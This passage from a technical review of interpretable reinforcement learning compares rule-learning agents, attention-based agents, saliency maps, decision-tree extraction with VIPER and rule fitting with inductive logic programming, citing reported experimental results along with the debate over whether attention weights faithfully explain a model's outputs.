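One reply is that the predicates do not determine the policy. The same predicates can form good or bad rules, so people learn something by seeing which rules the agent found. Nobody programmed the STACK agent to make its first move at random, or the 3Fishes agent to swim up when the other fish is bigger. People can see these faults because the rules the agent learned are separate from the predicates the designers chose. The designers' assumptions are also easy to inspect, since they are in a short list of predicates.

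A second reply is to have people supply less, starting with the templates. DERRL needs no templates, although people still set the maximum number of rules per action and may add constraints that rule out redundant conditions. *Differentiable Logic Machines* (Zimmer, Feng and colleagues, 2021) also attaches weights to predicates instead of whole rules. *ANDRE* (2026), a rule learner that uses attention, learns whether to include, negate or leave out each possible condition. All three still start from predicates with fixed meanings.

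*Deduction with Induction*, presented by Zhang, Zeng and colleagues at IJCAI 2025, introduces HRL-ID, which removes the need to write rules that guide training. The agent uses attention scores over predicates to extract rules while it learns, and replaces the rules when its success rate at a sub-goal changes enough. If a rule's conditions hold, the rule selects the next sub-goal and a network carries it out. Otherwise, a learned policy or random exploration decides. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, one rule sends the agent to the key if it doesn't have it yet.

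People still supply the predicates and sub-goals in HRL-ID. Its published rules also name particular objects, such as the key or the left ladder, so they don't automatically cover new ones. To reuse the key rule in Kangaroo, the system maps "key" to the more general "collection" and then to "apple". Zhang and colleagues report that the transferred rules helped later in training, and say that choosing what to generalise needs further research.

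Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, presented at the AAMAS conference, go furthest, because their system can also learn the predicates. It is a network with one layer of "and" units and one layer of "or" units. Its inputs range from −1 (false) to 1 (true), and each unit computes

y = tanh(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), with b = δ(max|wᵢ| − Σ|wᵢ|).

A unit acts as an "and" when δ is 1 and as an "or" when δ is −1. For example, if a unit has two inputs, both with a weight of 6, then δ = 1 gives b = 6 − 12 = −6. Two true inputs produce tanh(12 − 6) ≈ 1, while one true and one false input produce tanh(0 − 6) ≈ −1. With δ = −1, b is 6, so one true input is enough to make the output about 1. After training, the program sets every weight to −6, 0 or 6 and translates the units into rules.

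In Door Corridor, the agent has to turn, open three doors and reach the end. It sees a 3 × 3 block of tiles, from which another network learns true-or-false features. One trained agent had only three rules: turn right if features 5 and 8 are true, move forward if feature 2 is true, and toggle if feature 3 is true. Feature 3 meant a closed door directly ahead, which fits the toggle action. Feature 2, under one possible definition, meant a wall in the top right corner of the view. The corridor's layout never changed, so the agent could apparently use that wall as a sign that the way was clear.

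Baugh and colleagues also changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal instead of stepping onto it. They edited these rules by hand and converted them back into a network. The edited agent finished the new task in the fewest possible steps without retraining, while a plain network trained on the original task failed.

The translation into rules is not always exact. Of 32 training runs in Door Corridor, 26 produced an agent that finished in time, and 25 of those became working rule programs. In Blackjack, agents won 42.2% of games before the conversion and 40.8% after it. Rounding the weights had given equal importance to some conditions that the network had weighted differently. Unlike the rules of NUDGE and DERRL, these rules contain no variables, so they do not extend to an arbitrary number of objects.

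| System | What people or a language model supply | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| NLRL | predicates, templates | rules, helper predicates |
| NUDGE | predicates, limits on their use, starting rules | further conditions, weights |
| DERRL | predicates, number of rules, optional constraints | conditions of each rule |
| BlendRL | predicates, rules | weights, neural policy |
| HRL-ID | predicates, sub-goals | rules for choosing sub-goals, neural skills |
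| Neural DNF-MT, Door Corridor | the grid of tiles | predicates, rules |

Learning the predicates weakens the objection but brings back part of the original problem. A learned predicate such as "Feature 2" has no meaning until someone finds one. Baugh and colleagues look for that meaning after training, using a program that searches for a small set of observations that matches when the feature is true. The rule is still the agent's policy, but the explanation of its terms is now post hoc.

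## Self-attention as a learned substitute for logical relations

An agent can also relate objects without any predicates. *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo et al., 2018) builds an agent around self-attention, which computes a table of pairwise weights. A large weight between a blue key and a blue lock would link them, partly as `samecolor(X,Y)` does in a rule. Nobody has to specify the relation in advance, but anyone inspecting the weight has to work out which relation it represents.

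The agent does not use inductive logic programming or first-order logic, although Heuillet and colleagues describe it that way. Their description fits relational reinforcement learning, the older field that Zambaldi and colleagues say inspired them. Zambaldi and colleagues kept that field's idea that an agent should reason about objects and relations, but they built it into the structure of a neural network. The agent learns no rules, and the closest thing to a relation that a person can inspect is a table of attention weights.

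### From image to action

The agent turns an image into an action in five steps.

1. *Make entities.* Two convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of cells, each with 24 numbers that describe a small patch. The program adds the cell's coordinates and treats every cell as an entity, whether it shows a key or bare floor.
2. *Compare.* The network computes three vectors for each entity: a query, a key vector (which has nothing to do with keys for doors) and a value. It multiplies each entity's query with the key vectors of all entities, which gives one score per pair.
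3. *Mix.* The scores become weights, and each entity receives the average of all the values in those proportions.
4. *Update.* Between two and four *heads* do this in parallel, each with its own queries, key vectors and values. A small network combines their results and adds them to the entity. The agent can repeat this whole *block* several times.
5. *Act.* For each feature, the program keeps only the largest value found in any entity. Four more layers turn the result into probabilities for moving up, down, left or right.

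Steps 2 and 3 amount to one formula,

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where the rows of Q, K and V are the entities' queries, key vectors and values, and d is the length of a key vector. The softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the sum of its row.

In a small example with a blue key, a yellow key and a blue door, each vector has four numbers, which stand for "blue", "yellow", "key" and "door". Each entity's key vector describes the entity itself, so it is (1, 0, 1, 0) for the blue key, (0, 1, 1, 0) for the yellow key and (1, 0, 0, 1) for the door. Each query describes the entity's counterpart, so the door's query is (2, 0, 2, 0), for "blue" and "key". Its dot products with the three key vectors are 4, 2 and 2. Dividing by √4 gives 2, 1 and 1, and the exponentials of these are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72. Dividing each exponential by their sum, 12.83, gives the door's attention weights,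 which are 0.58 for the blue key, 0.21 for the yellow key and 0.21 for the door itself.

| Entity being updated | Query | from blue key | from yellow key | from blue door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue key | (2, 0, 0, 2) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| yellow key | (0, 2, 0, 2) | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| blue door | (2, 0, 2, 0) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The scene contains no yellow door, so a colour-matching rule would not apply to the yellow key. But each row of attention weights must add up to 1, so the yellow key takes 42% of its update from a door it cannot open. Attention also blends the objects' values. If these values were the three objects' column numbers, 2, 5 and 4, the door would receive about 3.1, which matches none of them. Doubling the queries would raise the largest weight in the door's row to 0.79 and lower the blended value to 2.5.

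This example is easy to read because its four numbers have labels. The trained agent's vectors have 64 unlabelled numbers, and the network also normalises them, a step the example leaves out.

### Box-World

Zambaldi and colleagues designed Box-World, a game in which an agent has to reason about relations. The room measures 12 × 12 pixels, and a key is a single coloured pixel. A box is two pixels wide. The right pixel is the lock, which has the colour of the key that opens it, and the left pixel shows the contents, usually another key. One box contains a white gem.

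Each key works only once but may fit several locks, so the agent has to work out which box leads towards the gem and which leads to a dead end. The reward is 10 for collecting the gem, 1 for opening each correct box and −1 for opening a wrong one, which also ends the level.

The agents trained on levels that required opening up to four boxes. A control agent had extra convolutional layers in place of the attention blocks. Convolutional layers combine only neighbouring cells at each step, whereas attention can link a key and a lock at opposite ends of the room.

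| Levels solved | With attention | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | over 98% | under 75% |
| 6 boxes to open | over 88% | 5% |
| 8 or 10 boxes to open | over 88% | 0% |
| New key–lock pairs | 97% | 13% |

The last row is stronger evidence than its label suggests because these key–lock pairs did occur during training, but only in dead ends, where the agent lost a point and the level ended when it opened the lock. An agent that had memorised which pairs led to reward would have avoided them.

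The comparison with the control is less clear, because the control had not mastered even the training levels. Its collapse on longer levels shows that this network did not learn the task well, but another network without attention might still generalise if it did.

One attention block was enough when the dead ends were one box long, but the agent needed more when they were three boxes long. Zambaldi and colleagues had expected this, since a second block can relate entities that already contain the results of the first.

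### What the heads linked

To interpret the weights, Zambaldi and colleagues looked at the rows for objects on the path to the gem. Most of each key's weight went to the locks it could open in one head, and to the agent's own pixel in another, which they suggest may help with navigation.

A head could produce the first pattern merely by comparing pixels for similarity, because a key and its lock have exactly the same colour values. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with arbitrary codes in place of colours, so that a key's code did not resemble its lock's. Attention still linked keys to the locks they could open, and locks to their keys, so the network must have learned these pairings from experience.

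The weights therefore contain information about which keys open which locks. Zambaldi and colleagues inspected the weights without changing them, so they did not test whether the agent's choices depend on that information. The pattern also doesn't show the hardest part of the decision, which is choosing between matching locks. If a blue key fits two locks, one on the way to the gem and one in a dead end, the head highlights both. The choice between them happens somewhere in the other heads, the later blocks or the final layers.

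### StarCraft II with and without attention

The same paper reports results on seven mini-games from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which the player commands many units. The agent with attention set new records in six of them and beat a human grandmaster in four. Comparing its scores with those of the control agent shows how much of this was due to attention.

| Mini-game | Best earlier agent | Control | With attention | Grandmaster |
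|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move To Beacon | 26 | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Collect Mineral Shards | 104 | 187 | 196 | 177 |
| Find And Defeat Zerglings | 50 | 61 | 62 | 61 |
| Defeat Roaches | 132 | 295 | 303 | 215 |
| Defeat Zerglings And Banelings | 125 | 602 | 736 | 727 |
| Collect Minerals And Gas | 3,351 | 5,055 | 4,906 | 7,566 |
| Build Marines | 6 | 120 | 123 | 133 |

On Defeat Roaches, the agent with attention scored 171 points above the earlier record, and the control scored 163 above it. Most of the progress evidently came from what the two agents shared, including a better learning algorithm, longer training and more careful tuning. Attention made a large difference only on Defeat Zerglings And Banelings. Zambaldi and colleagues write that their relational agent did at least as well as the control on every mini-game, but their figures show that it did worse on Collect Minerals And Gas.

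Generalisation was also tested by training agents to collect minerals with two marines and then giving them five. The best training run with attention did better than the best without it, but results varied widely between runs, and the advantage shrank in larger networks.

### Attention that selects the parts of a rule

*Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning* (Yang and Song, 2019) uses attention weights to select the parts of a logical rule. The system learns rules that explain known facts, such as which objects appear in a photograph, but it is not a reinforcement-learning agent.

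Each predicate becomes a table with a row and a column for every object, and a 1 wherever the relation holds. Multiplying two tables chains their relations. If block c is on b and b is on a, multiplying the table for `on` by itself puts a 1 at the pair (c, a). The system has to choose which table to use at each step, how long the chain should be, and how to join several chains with "and" and "not". As in Evans and Grefenstette's system, weights blend the options during training. Afterwards, the program keeps only the option with the largest weight at each choice, which leaves an ordinary rule:

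`person(X) :- inside(X,Y), car(Y), on(Z,X), clothing(Z).`

The weights depend only on the predicate the rule should explain, so the same rule holds for every photograph. Yang and Song also tested the extracted rules instead of the blend. On 150 kinds of object, the top prediction from the rules was correct 51% of the time, compared with 53% for a neural classifier that used visual features. With five predictions allowed, accuracy was only 52% for the rules but 81% for the classifier.

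*Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) adapted this approach to agents. Its system, NSRL, receives the state as tables of predicates. One set of attention weights selects a predicate for each of up to four steps, and another selects the length of the chain. The confidence in a rule is the product of these weights. For example, if the three conditions below had weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and chains of length three had a weight of 0.7, the confidence would be about 0.45.

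`move(X,Z) :- top(X), on(X,Y), on(Y,Z).`

Ma and colleagues extracted this rule, among others, for the blocks world. The rule works if Y stands on the floor, because Z is then the floor and the agent unstacks X. In a taller tower, Z is a block with Y on top of it, so the agent cannot put X there. NSRL had no predicate for the floor and could refer to it only by following a chain down the tower.

The agents trained with four blocks. With seven, NSRL performed about as well as NLRL, Jiang and Luo's rule learner, without needing its templates:

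| Task, 7 blocks | NSRL | NLRL | Plain network | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK | 0.864 | 0.855 | 0.762 | 0.880 |
| STACK | 0.826 | 0.791 | −0.923 | 0.880 |
| ON | 0.798 | 0.839 | −0.980 | 0.860 |

Ma and colleagues' plain network did far better on UNSTACK than Jiang and Luo's, which scored −0.980. Ma and colleagues varied which four of the seven blocks appeared in training, so Jiang and Luo's single starting position probably caused some of their network's failure.

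In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, NSRL chose which of six named locations to head for, and a neural controller carried out the movement. It learned to fetch the key and leave through the door about as quickly as an agent that used neural networks for both tasks. One extracted rule sends the man to the door if he has the key and `keyToDoor(key,door)` holds. The researchers added this predicate by hand to state that the door needs the key. They also assumed an oracle that reads every symbol correctly from the screen.

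NUDGE and DERRL use their rules to select actions directly, but the rules extracted from NSRL do not control the agent. This is the main difference between NSRL and the other two. NSRL's attention weights change from state to state, and another network for each type of action processes the result before the agent acts. Ma and colleagues chose the published rules by hand from those with the highest weights and concede that these rules are "not always true".

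### Masks and human labels

Attention can also restrict what the agent sees. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) blank out every pixel outside the detected objects before the image reaches an ordinary deep network. They compare this to "hard attention" because each pixel is either kept or removed, but the masking is a fixed procedure with no learned weights.

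They tested the method on Pong, where agents tend to follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In one changed version, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In another, the opponent is invisible.

| Input | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 21 | −4.4 | – |
| Image with background removed | 21 | 20 | 21 |
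| White boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
| List of object properties | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent that received a readable list of objects relied on the shortcut most heavily, so readable inputs evidently do not prevent a network from using the wrong ones. The masks left the opponent visible in training, yet the agents learned to play without relying on it. Blüml and colleagues attribute this to the masks combined with the convolutional network's bias towards nearby objects, since the ball touches the paddle. They conclude that agents can avoid Pong's shortcut without symbols, but add that the benefit was inconsistent across games.

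A mask shows only that the agent did not use the background of the current image, not which of the remaining objects mattered. The background can also matter. In Riverraid, the masks removed the river, and the agents learned its course by playing. When the researchers straightened the river, the agent with the background removed scored 2,904, compared with 6,689 for the agent that saw the full image.

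*Learning to Explain* (Ji, Li and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) trains attention weights to match human labels. Its agent, Concept-PPO, divides the screen into patches, masks those it treats as irrelevant, and computes a weight between each remaining patch and each of a few named concepts, such as "ball". People label a collection of screens in advance. A separate network learns from these labels and supplies target weights throughout the agent's training, which rewards good play and penalises differences from the targets.

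The link from concepts to actions is unusually simple. The score of action i before the final softmax is

Σ γ_c(x) · β_c,i,

where γ_c(x) is the average weight that the patches of image x give to concept c, and β_c,i is a learned number that does not depend on the image. A person can therefore calculate exactly how much each concept added to each action. Ji and colleagues prove a related property: lowering one concept's weight never brings the agent's behaviour closer to what that concept alone would recommend.

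But under this formula, the image also influences the action only through one number per concept. In Pong, the labelled concepts were the player, the ball and the opponent, so the policy receives three numbers, none of which explicitly gives the ball's height. The agent still scored 20.2 out of 21. The earlier layers presumably encode the ball's position in the size of the weight on "ball", in which case a larger weight need not mean that the ball matters more.

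Concept-PPO scored higher than an ordinary PPO agent in five of six Atari games, though over only five test episodes each. Ji and colleagues also showed explanations to 30 people. For comparison, they included the agent from Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, which gets visual information only through its attention heads. In each of three games, no majority of participants agreed on what any of its four heads was following. Depending on the head, 18% to 50% of participants found what it was following meaningless or hard to tell.

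Participants found Concept-PPO much clearer, and in every game over 70% preferred it. They first saw a key to its colours and a list of the concepts it was trained to use, which made their task easier. Their answers measure whether an explanation matches what people expect, and an agent could meet those expectations without using the highlighted objects as a person would.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

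Language researchers have argued about this problem since 2019, mostly using text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) examined networks that assign a weight to each word in a text and base their answer on the weighted average. They argued that if the weights explain the answer, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers.

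They first compared the weights with two such measures: how strongly the output responds to small changes in a word, and how much it changes when the word is removed. For film reviews, the rank correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.37 with the first measure and about 0.3 with the second. For sports messages, it was 0.14 or less with both.

"Attention is not Explanation" changed a trained network's attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the prediction. The paper also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network had given a large weight to "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same prediction. A reader shown the second set would have drawn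 a very different conclusion about why the network made that prediction.

However, changing the weights did change the answer for medical records showing that a patient had diabetes, where a few words were decisive. The weights also agreed much better with the other measures in a simpler network that processed each word separately (around 0.65 for film reviews). Jain and Wallace suspect that the more complex network's reading stage causes the problem, because it mixes information between words before the weights apply. The weight on "waste" then applies to a summary of the surrounding text, stored at that word's position.

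*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the conclusion drawn from altered weights. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights directly, separately for each text. Replacing them this way does not show that any real network would produce the alternative weights. Even if one would, the existence of a second explanation does not make the first false.

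They proposed four tests of their own:

- *Is attention needed?* They fixed all weights to be equal and retrained the network. On news articles, accuracy (measured by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Where attention contributes so little, they argue, its weights cannot explain much. On diabetes records it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- *How much do weights vary anyway?* They trained the same network from eight random starting points. On some diabetes records the weights differed considerably between runs, so finding different weights by a deliberate search was less remarkable.
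- *Are the weights useful elsewhere?* They gave the weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On diabetes records it scored 0.404 with equal weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.753 with weights from the original network.
- *Can a whole network learn misleading weights?* They trained a second network to copy the first one's predictions while making its weights as different as possible.

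The last test succeeded, but less dramatically than the search for individual texts. On film reviews, the second network was as accurate as the first, and its weights differed from the first network's by 0.405 out of a maximum of 0.693. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave weights from such networks to the simpler network, its score fell to 0.503 on diabetes records and to 0.700 on film reviews, where equal weights did better. The original weights evidently contained information about the words that the misleading weights lacked.

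Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one. Attention can supply a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to a reader, but it does not reliably supply a *faithful* one, which identifies what determined the output.

Later results have not settled the matter. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the fourth test failed to produce a network with clearly different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that misleading weights are easiest to find where the output is a choice between two classes. In contrast, *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of weight. The words with the largest weights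 influenced the output more than those with the smallest, but many words often had to be removed before the decision changed.

Giving attention weights their own training can evidently make them more convincing without making them more faithful, a result that bears directly on Concept-PPO. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), people preferred weights trained this way in 34.7% of cases and ordinary weights in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But a reader who checked the words from the largest trained weight downwards would have needed about 17 attempts to find the most influential one, more than by picking words at random.

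*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (November 2026) still described faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and can give conflicting results.

### What carries over to agents

Most of these experiments used text classifiers with an older kind of network, so their numerical results are weak evidence about game-playing agents. The reasons behind the results apply better to such agents. One is that attention mixes information between entities. In Zambaldi's agent, each entity initially describes an area of only 3 × 3 pixels, so the weights in the first block refer to fairly definite places. After that block, every entity contains information from the whole room. A large weight on the blue key's cell in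 a second block may therefore reflect something else that the first block stored there. The weights are easiest to interpret in the agent with one block, but that agent was sufficient only for the easier levels.

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) points out that agents with a memory compute their attention weights from both the whole observation and that memory. The pattern of weights can therefore carry information about parts of the screen that it does not highlight. Concept-PPO's three numbers for Pong appear to be an example.

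The control agents also provide a rough version of Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test, although they replaced attention with convolutions instead of equal weights. Attention clearly mattered in Box-World, so its weights there are worth interpreting. On Defeat Roaches, the control scored 295 and the agent with attention scored 303, so a map of the attention weights would be much weaker evidence of how the agent wins.

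Researchers can change the world an agent acts in, which gives agents an advantage over text classifiers. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires a faithful explanation to predict the effects of interventions, and requires those interventions to produce states the model was trained for. Overwriting attention weights by hand easily violates the second requirement, but moving or recolouring an object in a game usually does not. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) used changes to the game to test explanations that people had based on heat maps.

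In DoorKey, a researcher could swap the colours of the two keys and change nothing else. If the door's largest attention weight moves to the other key but the agent still walks to the nearer one, that weight did not determine the choice. If the agent also changes direction, colour influenced its choice, though possibly not through that weight.

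## The case for explaining a plain network after training

Researchers can test any agent, including a plain deep network, by swapping the colours of two keys and watching where the agent goes. Supporters of post-hoc explanation argue that if experiments can reveal what drives a network's behaviour, its designers don't have to restrict it in advance.

Researchers who train a plain network first and explain it afterward do so mainly because such a network can be more capable. A list of predicates, a rule template or a fixed number of latents is a guess, made before training, about what the task requires. If the guess is wrong, the agent can't correct it. An unrestricted network can find a solution that nobody anticipated, and researchers can keep improving their explanation without retraining the network.

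Drawing on earlier work, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) argue in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* that deep networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because simpler models cannot represent the same behaviour. In a pole-balancing task, a decision tree they extracted from a trained network earned the maximum reward of 200. A method that trained a tree without such a network reached 104.3 after 200,000 episodes. The best way to get a readable policy may therefore still be to train a network first and then extract a simpler model from it.

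### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for models that are readable by design when decisions have serious consequences, as in medicine or criminal justice. An explanation can't agree with a black box everywhere, because it could then replace the box. If it agrees 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of the explanations to distrust. The problem is worse for an agent, which makes many decisions in a row. If a set of fitted rules had an independent 90% chance of matching each action, it would match every action in a 20-step episode only about 12% of the time.

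Even perfect agreement would not prove that the explanation gives the right reasons. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a fitted model could use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS did not. Similarly, a rule about distance could fit DoorKey's colour-matching agent perfectly and still give the wrong reason.

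Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate. Three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS does. In a project on New York's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data, but reading the results and correcting the data improved the predictions significantly.

These examples all use data with meaningful columns, and none involves reinforcement learning. An agent that receives a list of objects works with fairly similar data, unlike an agent that learns from pixels. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that some readability can be built into vision models without losing accuracy.

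### Heat maps and changes to the game

A *saliency map* is a heat map that shows how strongly each part of an image influences a network's output. One method calculates how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Another blurs a small region and measures how much the policy changes. A third paints over a whole object with the background colour and compares the Q-values before and after.

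A saliency map shows which parts of an input the network is sensitive to, but not how it uses them. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same.

Atrey and colleagues found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

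They then tested three of their own explanations by changing the game state instead of blurring pixels, so the agent still saw a normal screen.

The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The heat map highlighted a "tunnel" through the bricks, which fits a popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But the highlight weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right, so it depended on the tunnel's location. If the agent recognised tunnels in general, the highlight should have followed the tunnel.

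In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Atrey and colleagues altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or showing random numbers. These alterations changed the agent's rewards by different amounts, usually because it died early, but the brightness of the score on the map hardly changed. The map correctly indicated that the agent relied on the score display, which few people would suspect, but it didn't show how the agent used it.

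The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on how bright they were in the saliency map. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but can't confirm them. They tested one type of agent on two games, so their results don't show how often such explanations fail elsewhere.

### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

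A *surrogate* is a complete readable policy that imitates the network. Saulières counts 34 papers that build one, half of them using decision trees. VIPER, the algorithm that Bastani and colleagues introduced and that SCoBots use, works as follows:

1. *Play.* In the first round the trained network plays the game, and in later rounds the newest tree plays. The program records the states they visit.
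2. *Label.* The network supplies the action it would take in each of these states.
3. *Pool.* The program adds the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. *Weight.* It draws a new sample from the pool, choosing each state with a probability proportional to V(s) − min Q(s, a). This is the network's estimate of how much the worst action would cost.
5. *Fit.* A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the sample.
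6. *Choose.* After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that performs best in tests.

The tree has to play because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never visit, and the tree needs to learn what to do there. The weighting focuses training on the decisions that matter. In Pong, for example, the Q-values might range from 0.78 to 0.80 while the ball is far away, and from 0 to 0.90 when it is about to pass the paddle. The weights would then be 0.02 and 0.90, so the second state would be 45 times as likely to be sampled.

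| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

An older method without the weighting needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score in Atari Pong. Both methods' trees took seven numbers describing the ball and paddle as input, rather than the image.

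Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a program can prove properties of them. In the simplified Pong, they used a solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. The solver found a case in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen and the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. After they added one test at the top of the tree, the solver proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

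The original network did not make that mistake, although it may make others. The tree is therefore a different policy, and reading it can mislead people about the network. SCoBots avoid this problem because the tree replaces the network.

The size of VIPER's trees remains a problem. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can trace a decision through a deep VIPER tree but can't work through the computation themselves. Some of that size may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees don't balance size and performance as well as possible.

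### Logical rules fitted to an agent's behaviour

Saulières lists only two papers that fit rules to an agent after training. A newer paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026), uses ILP to describe agents that learned without any rules. It comes from the research group behind the DoorKey rule.

People first define the predicates. A program then turns every recorded step into an example. If the agent slowed down while another car was crossing nearby, the rules should conclude `slower` from those facts, and not `idle` or `faster`. An existing ILP system called ILASP searches for the shortest rules that fit. The researchers repeat this at several points during training and compare the results using four metrics:

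| Metric | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate of an action | among the steps where the agent took the action, the share where the rules also recommend it | 30 of 40 steps: 0.75 |
| Feature coverage of a predicate | its share of all the conditions in the rules | 3 of 10 conditions: 0.30 |
| Syntactic distance for an action | 1 − (lists of conditions found in both rule sets ÷ lists found in either) | 1 of 3 lists shared: 0.67 |
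| Semantic distance in a state | 1 − (conclusions of both rule sets ÷ conclusions of either) | {left} and {left, forward}: 0.50 |

The semantic and syntactic distances between two rules can differ. If an environment measures distance in whole cells, a rule with the condition "more than 3 cells away" always gives the same result as one with "at least 4 cells away", so their semantic distance is 0, but their syntactic distance is 1.

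The other two metrics can be misleading. The activation rate excludes steps where the rules recommend an action the agent did not take, so a rule to go faster in every situation would score a perfect 1 for "faster". Feature coverage measures how often a predicate appears in the rules, which may not match how much the agent depends on it.

In the driving task, a car has to cross an intersection among up to 14 others by slowing down, speeding up or keeping its speed. The fitted rules depend mainly on the distance to other vehicles and whether they are crossing, and hardly at all on which vehicles are in the same lane or directly ahead. The activation rate was high for slowing down and speeding up but lower for keeping the same speed, which the agent did in many different situations. The paper's text describes this agent as a DQN, but its graph captions call it a simple tabular agent, so it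 is unclear whether these results concern a deep network.

In the warehouse task, two agents cooperate in an 11 × 10 grid with 32 shelves, two of which are due for delivery at any time. Both agents use neural networks trained with a multi-agent version of PPO. Under one fitted rule, the agent moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

During training, the overall activation rate rose from about 8% to almost 30%. Veronese and colleagues interpret this as growing agreement between the rules and the agents. But they define the overall rate as the sum of the rates for the separate actions, so even at the end the rules recommended the agent's actual action in at most about 30% of steps. By Rudin's standard, the rules are a poor explanation of the policy as a whole.

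The increase came from loading a shelf, while the rates for movement stayed almost constant. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because loading has one clear purpose, whereas an agent can replace a right turn with three left turns. Some of the movement rules are hard to accept as reasons. For example, one rule is that an agent with a requested shelf should move forward if the other agent is anywhere to its east.

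The researchers also altered the facts given to the rules, for example changing "carrying a requested shelf" to "carrying another shelf". The activation rate fell most when they changed what the agent was carrying or where the requested shelves were. When they applied the rules to larger warehouses with up to 80 shelves, the rates generally fell, but the rate for loading stayed fairly high.

In the Adversary task, two agents try to stay near a target and keep a third away from it. The third agent sees two landmarks but doesn't know which is the target. After some training, its activation rates for moving up and down fell to zero. Veronese and colleagues say it rarely moved vertically because the landmarks were often at nearly the same height, although they also describe the landmarks' positions as random.

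The two defenders had the same goal, but the semantic distance between their rules was almost as large as that between a defender's rules and the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues suggest that each defender covered a different landmark. The distances kept changing after the agents' rewards levelled off, which they take as evidence that the policies were still changing.

Both conclusions are uncertain because the distances are between the fitted rules, not the networks. When the rules leave much of the behaviour unexplained, two rule sets can differ even if the policies are the same. Fitting rules to two recordings of one unchanged agent would show how large this effect is.

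### Plans inside a Sokoban network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the search for explanations in a network's internal numbers. Its most detailed results for a reinforcement-learning agent are about Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that learned the game without a built-in planner or a model of how the game works. Its network has three layers of memory, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The network updates every layer three times before each move. The researchers tested in three stages whether the agent plans.

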